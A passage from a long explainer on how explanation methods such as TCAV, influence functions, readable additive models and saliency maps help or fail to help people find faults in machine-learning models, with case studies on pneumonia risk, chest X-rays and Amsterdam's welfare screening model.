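S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for photograph x, and h turns them into the zebra score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

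Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a direction, which can score highly by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs, and discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test ruled out "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer of a well-known network.

In tests on two widely used image networks, TCAV showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", although the networks had no label for gender. Another test used a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the model's output for mild disease was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. A doctor who saw this result wanted to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight. The developers therefore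 had a specific fault to investigate, described in terms that the doctor could judge.

Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV's scores with a direct test of what networks had learned. They trained networks on photographs that had captions, some incorrect, written on them, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results.

TCAV's main limitation is that the user must name the concept first. If a network recognises a disease by a hospital's tag on the X-ray, TCAV can reveal this only to someone who thinks to test for tags. If the tests find no problem, that result therefore applies only to the concepts tested. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examine the need to know what to test for experimentally in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

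The concept also picks up any associations in the examples used to define it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example CEOs wore suits. The score also counts only whether S is positive, so a concept with a weak positive effect on every photograph scores higher than one with a strong positive effect on only half of them.

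Like other gradient-based methods, TCAV needs white-box access. In principle, an auditor with that access to a bank's neural network could collect the records of seasonal workers and test whether their pattern of earnings raises the estimated risk, even if the bank doesn't record who is a seasonal worker. However, Kim and colleagues tested TCAV only on images and left other types of data to future work.

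### Tracing an output to the training data

Many faults begin in the training data. Data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a given training example were missing. The most direct method is to delete the example and retrain the model, but a bank whose model was trained on 100,000 past borrowers would have to retrain it 100,000 times to test each one.

Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from a branch of statistics that studies how sensitive results are to individual data points. Suppose a model has n training examples, and its loss L measures how wrong it is on a given case. Removing training example z changes the loss on a test case t by approximately

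(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) shows how training on the example shifts the model's parameters, and ∇L(t) shows how shifting the parameters affects the loss on the test case. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total loss curves, and so how much the other examples limit that shift. A positive result means the model would do worse on the test case without the example, and a negative result means it would do better.

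Koh and Liang used estimates of each training example's influence to find mislabelled data. They took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, flipped a random 10% of the labels, and trained a simple classifier. They then ranked the emails by how much each one influenced the model's prediction for that same email. A wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar emails, so the model tends to fit it only because that email is in the training data. Checking the emails starting with the most influential uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking at random or starting with the emails the model fitted worst.

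In a second experiment, the method revealed a fault in a model that was hard to spot from its weights. Koh and Liang trained the model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They had deleted 20 of the 24 children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. The weight on the "child" feature did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when Koh and Liang traced one of the wrong predictions back to the training data, they found that each of the four children had influenced it 30 to 40 times as much as any other patient. A developer who saw this would know to collect more data on children.

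### Cost and reliability on large networks

The formula takes a lot of computation for large models. Calculating H and inverting it takes around np² + p³ operations for a model with p parameters, and p³ is already 10¹⁸ for a network with a million parameters. Koh and Liang avoided the inversion with an approximation, and later methods simplify H further.

The theory also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of neural networks. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes on a network that broke these assumptions, but it had only 2,616 parameters. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and less accurate on larger networks, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that in large language models the estimates can correspond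 only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data.

Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) tested predictions for 50 training examples on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It repeated the test 50 times because training is partly random. Each repetition trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

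Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, largely solved the accuracy problem for some models. Their method works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate exactly how a small change in each example's weight would have affected the final output. To test it, they removed random 1% portions of the data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. On an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. On a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions were less accurate when they removed more of the data.

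MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it repeats this for every prediction it explains. A bank could do this for one disputed refusal but probably not for thousands. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by analysing mixtures of predictions together and estimating the individual scores from the results.

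Long training runs remain a problem. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to a full run of about 30,500 steps, the numbers grew so large that 45% of the scores were unusable. With the overflow fixed, the correlation between the scores and the results of retraining was about 0.2, close to chance. Over stretches of 100 steps on a larger model, it was between 0.86 and 0.99. These results are compatible with those of Ilyas and Engstrom, who tested a small image network and the fine-tuning of existing language models, both of which take much less training.

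Lee and colleagues also found that the patterns for whole categories of data carried over when they repeated the training with a different random seed, but the ranking of individual examples did not. A developer can therefore put more trust in a finding that worked arithmetic examples matter than in one about a particular document.

Predicting the effect of removing training text is different from finding the text a person would recognise as the source. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that supported a given fact, such as Paris being the capital of France. They checked whether three influence methods, not including MAGIC, ranked those sentences highly. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and the figure was 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. Most of the other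 sentences in that model's top ten mentioned only one half, such as Paris. These sentences may still have helped the model, since it can learn from single mentions, but an auditor should not assume that a top-ranked document states the claim under investigation.

These problems are manageable for a bank with a simple scoring model. Influence estimates are accurate on such models, and the bank can confirm a suspicion by correcting or deleting the suspect records and retraining. For a large language model, the rankings are better treated as leads to investigate.

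### Which method suits which question

| Question about the model | Method | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| What could this applicant change to get the loan? | Counterfactual explanation | A distance measure and a list of features she can change |
| Did an error in her file cause the refusal? | Counterfactual explanation | Her correct details, to compare with the answer |
| Did her race or sex affect the decision? | Counterfactual explanation that can vary it | A model that takes race or sex as an input |
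| Does the model rely on a pattern that no input records? | TCAV | Examples of the pattern and white-box access |
| Which training records may have wrong labels? | Influence functions | The training data, white-box access and someone to check the records |
| Why does the model fail on a small group? | Influence functions | The training data, white-box access and a case the model got wrong |

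## Models simple enough to read directly

The methods described so far add a second calculation to a model that people cannot read. The bank could instead use an interpretable-by-design model, whose own calculation is the explanation. Common types are scoring lists, small decision trees and additive models.

### How readable models produce a prediction

A scoring list assigns points to a few facts and converts the total into a risk. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a five-item list that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24, for a total of two and a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record gets one point for the arrests and loses one for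 being 40 or over, for a total of zero and a risk of 26.9%. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the items and the points by searching for whole numbers from −10 to 10 that fit past cases well while using few items.

In a small decision tree, each path through the yes-or-no questions ends in a prediction. A rule list is a tree with a single chain of questions. An algorithm called CORELS finds the rule list that minimises

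share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older algorithms add one condition at a time without checking whether a different set would be better. Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

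ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a baseline, and fₖ is the curve for input k. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. For the loan applicant, the calculation might look like this:

| Part of the score | Her value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.2 |
| Income | £30,000 | +0.5 |
| Debt | £10,000 | +0.3 |
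| Time with employer | 1 year | +0.4 |
| Total | | −1.0 |

Her chance of default is 1 / (1 + e^1.0), or 27%. If the bank refuses anyone above 25%, it turns her down. She can see that paying off enough debt to bring that score to zero would lower her total to −1.3 and her risk to 21%, which would get her the loan. These scores don't need to be tested for faithfulness, because they are the numbers the bank's model adds up.

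An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, so that the effect of debt can depend on income, for example. An analyst can plot these pair terms as heat maps.

### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. AUC is the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived.

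The project also trained a less accurate system of readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping asthma patients alive.

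The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive treatment. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive or zero.

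Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They trained an additive model with pair terms on 9,847 of them and kept the rest for testing. The model had 56 terms, and its asthma graph again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They described two repairs. An expert could redraw the graph so that asthma raised the risk, or the term could be deleted, which sets its score to zero for everyone. Deletion does not bias the model's overall predictions, because each graph's scores average zero across the training patients.

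The graphs showed other problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients got earlier or more intensive care. The old rule system never learned a rule about chest pain, according to the AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently recorded normal rates as zero.

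The readable additive model was also accurate, with an AUC of 0.857, compared to 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the additive model roughly matched them.

Deleting the asthma term leaves the other terms unchanged, so if the model also picked up some of the effect of intensive care through a related input, such as wheezing, that part would remain. Caruana and colleagues did not report a trial of the edited model on patients. Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what the model is used for, which the term's graph does not show. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original model is right for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer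 wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can read, rather than black boxes with separate explanations. Her first reason is that these explanations can't be completely faithful to the model. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. Any explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten.

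This is a strong objection to methods that imitate a model, such as LIME, but it doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations, which can be exactly true of one applicant without reproducing the whole model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because a judge or loan officer often knows something that is not in the database, and a counterfactual does not show how much weight to give it.

An imitation can also predict a model's outputs accurately while relying on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, the reoffending tool, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can closely match one that does not.

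Complexity also causes practical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. And a developer who adds an explanation model to a faulty black box has two models to troubleshoot.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as credit records. On data from Broward County in Florida, a CORELS list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

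Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. When data is limited, many different models usually fit it about equally well. The larger this group of models, called the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a conjecture, and even if a simple model exists, Rudin acknowledges that finding it can be computationally hard and takes expertise that many organisations lack. Companies also have little reason to pay for the search, since it is difficult to charge for a three-line rule that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggested regulations that would favour readable models.

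### How much accuracy they lose

Several large comparisons support Rudin on tabular data (data in rows and columns). *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. Neither additive models nor neural networks were consistently better, although neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs.

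On tabular data, however, boosted trees are often more accurate than neural networks. They combine many decision trees without limiting each one to one or two inputs. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 types of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and reflect how often one model beats another. They also measured the gap between each model's error and the best model's, averaged across datasets.

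| Model, after tuning | Elo rating | Best model's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1475 | 7.8% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1409 | 9.4% |
| EBM | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Random forest | 1150 | 15.9% |

Given the Elo gap between CatBoost and the EBM, CatBoost should win on about 80% of datasets, so "no trade-off" is too strong as a general claim. But Elo does not show whether those wins are large enough to matter, and the EBM did better than the random forest, which is much harder to read.

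Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the results of *XNNTab* (2025), on a scale where 1 is perfect, logistic regression scored 0.70 and XGBoost 0.72 on one dataset. On another, logistic regression scored 0.36 and XGBoost 0.97, but a decision tree, which is also a simple model, scored 0.93. The bank therefore cannot tell from one simple model how much performance it would lose by choosing a readable one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions such as default. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably show which method would work best, so a bank would have to try several.

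Additive models do worst when inputs matter mainly in combination. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that adding pair terms to an EBM cut its average error in predicting bicycle hire from 99.8 to 49.4. The pair terms also made the model harder to read. Koike argues that EBM graphs are often too numerous and irregular to check against what experts know. Caruana and colleagues had a similar problem with a second model, which predicted hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. They showed only the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients. Koike's alternative allows each term only one smooth peak or dip. With 15 such terms, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models but usually less accurate than EBMs with pair terms.

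Images and text are harder for simple models to handle, because a single pixel or word means little without its surroundings. An additive model would need a vast number of interaction terms to represent a face or a sentence. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep neural networks as generally the best performers where data is plentiful, and Rudin accepts that they brought major gains in computer vision.

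For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same claim for the most challenging image benchmarks. The comparisons are part of the network's calculation, which is an advantage over a heatmap. But an ordinary deep network still determines which parts are similar, and nobody can read that step, so the model is only partly readable by the standard of a scoring list. Large language models have no readable substitute, so their developers and auditors still need other methods.

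### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair and readable model, called Smart Check, for screening welfare applications. It was an EBM that estimated whether an application deserved investigation. It used 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Staff then decided what to do, and could ask for bank statements or visit applicants at home. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, increase the share that were justified, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

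In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports analysed the code and results that the city disclosed. The investigative newsroom worked with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review, which published Guo and Geiger's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only the totals. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly, but the results were substantively the same.

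The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The results for people with and without Dutch nationality depended on the measure:

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
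| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. When the true rate differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with non-Western nationalities did even worse by that measure, and were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationalities.

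To correct this, the city reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. It gave more weight to cases that deserved investigation if the applicant had a Western nationality, and to cases that didn't if the applicant had a non-Western one, and less weight to the rest. Most of the gap between nationalities disappeared in testing, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Before the pilot, the city's entry in the algorithm register on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, described the model as better than staff at picking out applications to investigate and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

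From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the bias between nationalities had reversed, with Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often. Investigations increased, but the share that were justified barely changed. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, a problem the city could have fixed. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. Lighthouse Reports did not find out why the bias reversed.

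Being able to read the model did not prevent any of this. Nationality was not an input, so no curve could show a penalty for it. The city found the bias by comparing error rates between groups, which works just as well on a black box. The curves also could not show whether the training labels were right. The labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had applied them subjectively. Doctors could recognise the asthma term as dangerous because they knew how asthma affects someone with pneumonia, but welfare staff had no comparable knowledge of what the 15 curves should look like.

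## Whether explanations help developers find faults

Amsterdam's developers could see from error rates that Smart Check was biased, but not why the bias had reversed. Developers use explanation methods mainly to find the cause of a fault so that they can repair it.

### The debugging loop

Debugging with explanations usually follows six steps:

1. Suspect a fault, for example because the model does worse at a new site than it did in testing.
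2. Explain a selection of cases, including some that the model got wrong.
3. Form a hypothesis about what the model is relying on.
4. Test the hypothesis by changing that part of the input and checking whether the output changes.
5. Repair the data or the model.
6. Retest on data that does not share the fault.

Suppose the bank's model predicts defaults well in testing but badly at a branch the bank has just bought. SHAP gives a high score to the version of the application form. The developer remembers that the bank lent more freely when it used the old form, and suspects the model treats the old form as a sign of risk. Switching only the form version on a few hundred applications changes many of the estimates, which supports the suspicion. The developer deletes that column, retrains the model and tests it on the new branch's records.

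The fourth step guards against unfaithful explanations, and the sixth shows whether the repair worked. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) suggests judging explanations by how much a model's test performance improves after people use them to repair it. Few experiments measure this, and most end once someone has identified the fault.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where they arise. The training data may have wrong labels or contain a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in that data but is irrelevant to the task. If every bird in the training photographs is in front of a blue sky, the model may learn to recognise the sky rather than the bird. The model may be damaged, for instance by a coding error that replaces its trained weights with random numbers. Or the model may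 be sound but receive inputs unlike the ones it was trained on.

### Faults that explanations have exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately faulty model. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 new photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The model had misclassified two of the ten photographs, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

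Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw LIME's explanations. The study also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so LIME may not account for all of the improvement.

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people who were not machine-learning experts to help repair a model that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The model was 94.0% accurate on test posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. It had learned from message headers and authors' names. The team recruited participants online, showed them ten posts with the words that LIME ranked as most important, and asked which words the model should ignore. The team then deleted those words, retrained the model and repeated the process twice with new people. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes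 of work in total, the model did much better on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. It improved more when the posts covered a wide range of important words than when they were chosen at random.

Test scores would have misled a developer here, because a version the researchers had cleaned by hand scored lower on the test posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

Test scores also failed to reveal a fault in a well-known set of 9,963 photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 82% and 80%. Their heatmaps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied mostly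 on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag from a photograph, and it labelled a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar heatmaps. For the horse photographs, it produced four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags on upright photographs; and tags on wide ones.

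The grouping also revealed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they checked its heatmaps by eye. The network needed square images, so their software filled in the borders of each photograph. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced a plain blue strip, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes by the strip. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a fault nobody suspected, although a person still had to work out what the heatmaps in the group had in common.

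### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

Medical models have had similar faults, which could do more harm. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. A network trained on X-rays from two of the systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two but 0.815 on X-rays from the third, in Indiana.

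The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% in the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side.

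To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues trained networks on groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

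The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network looked in internal tests and the worse it did elsewhere.

Heatmaps played only a small part in this discovery. The test in Indiana revealed the problem, and the controlled training runs identified the cause. A developer who trusted the heatmaps might have covered up the metal tokens and wrongly considered the fault repaired, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues also had to inspect the X-rays to discover that two departments at Mount Sinai used different makes of scanner, one of which stored its images with the colours inverted.

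Heatmaps were more useful to DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 using the same approach as several recent papers, with positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image, as well as the lungs.

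DeGrave and colleagues then tested the hypothesis by swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative X-ray and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect on the negative X-ray, and none did on the positive one. This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap, although it comes from a single pair of images.

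Zech and colleagues recommended testing models at outside hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues replied that this may not be enough, because some spurious signals are present everywhere. For example, their networks could identify a patient's sex at new hospitals too. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a model that partly relied on sex could still do well in the outside test. An explanation might reveal that reliance when an accuracy figure could not. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients.

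That conclusion goes further than these cases can support. In all of them except the copyright tags and aeroplane borders that Lapuschkin and colleagues found, the researchers had planted the fault or already had reason to suspect one. Researchers are also more likely to publish a heatmap that reveals a fault than one that reveals nothing. To estimate how often explanations work, researchers have to plant faults and count the misses and false alarms as well as the successes.

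### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

A heatmap can help debug a model only if it depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps meet this condition, using trained image networks. They replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and made a new heatmap after each step.

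Plain gradient heatmaps changed as the network was damaged, as they should. But the heatmaps from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same even after the network had lost everything it had learned. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of damage. Someone judging by eye could have missed that the network no longer worked.

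In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images of handwritten digits, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compared such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. An outline of the bird looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird", whether or not the network used it.

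*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how widely this result applies. It modifies the test to remove confounding factors and describes several custom tasks on which Guided Backprop and plain gradients do equally well. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore be adequate for another task, but developers have to check whether it is.

He and colleagues propose a way to check an explanation method on the developer's own model. The developer continues training a copy of the model on images stamped with a small pattern, so that it gradually learns to give every stamped image the same label. A faithful explanation should highlight the pattern more as the model comes to rely on it. In one example, the correlation between highlighting and reliance was 0.979 for plain gradients and 0.607 for LIME. He and colleagues found that debugging worked better with the methods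 that did better in their tests.

### Testing several kinds of fault

The 2020 debugging tests covered faults in the data, the model and the inputs. To create a spurious signal, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network they trained on these images sorted empty backgrounds into the two classes with 97% accuracy. They also recruited 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model.

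| Fault | Heatmaps | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Highlighted the background with all 15 methods | Had doubts, but some still recommended the model |
| Wrong training labels | Looked much the same as with correct labels | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Weights replaced by random numbers | Barely changed with Guided Backprop and similar methods | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
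| Unfamiliar inputs | Sometimes looked normal | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

The heatmaps revealed the model's reliance on the spurious background, but the testers did not make full use of them. Most noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the photograph. Yet the model's median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model and 1 or 2 for the model with wrong labels.

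For the other faults, the testers looked at whether the model named the right breed. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may not do this in fields where they cannot judge the predictions themselves. A loan officer cannot tell from an application whether a predicted default will happen, so might rely more on the explanation.

The unfamiliar inputs also show that judging heatmaps by eye can miss differences between networks. Heatmaps of clothing looked similar whether the network had been trained on clothing or on everyday objects. But with most methods, the two networks' pixel rankings were almost unrelated, which a numerical comparison would have revealed.

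### When the developer does not know what to look for

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew that the fault was in the background. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the spurious signal is unknown. They planted three signals (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each signal appeared in the training images of only one class, such as children before puberty.

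Adebayo and colleagues first had to confirm that a model had learned the signal, which they did with a spurious score. For a tag, they started with images that had no tag and that the model did not assign to the tagged class, then added the tag to each one. The score is the fraction of these images that the model then assigns to the tagged class, so 90 out of 100 gives a score of 0.9. They counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal.

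Heatmaps of the faulty models usually highlighted the tag when the image contained one, but they mostly failed to show the blur. A developer who looked only at images without the signal would have had little chance of noticing anything specific, because the heatmaps had no tag or stripe to highlight.

The heatmaps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match and random images score close to 0. They did this both for models that relied on the tag and for sound models that ignored it:

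| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: ignores tag | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly more when the model did not use it than when it did. A developer could not have told from one of these heatmaps whether the model was faulty. Guided Backprop matched the tag best in the faulty models but also highlighted it strongly in the sound models, as one would expect of a method that mostly traces visible shapes.

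TCAV, which tests whether a named concept affects the output, detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms but missed the blur. The scores for other concepts, such as the bones that radiologists examine, did not reveal a fault. Influence functions had a similar limitation. They ranked more tagged training images highly for a faulty model, but the developer had to start from a tagged image and notice the pattern.

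Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not ready to deploy) to 5 (definitely ready). They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
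|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
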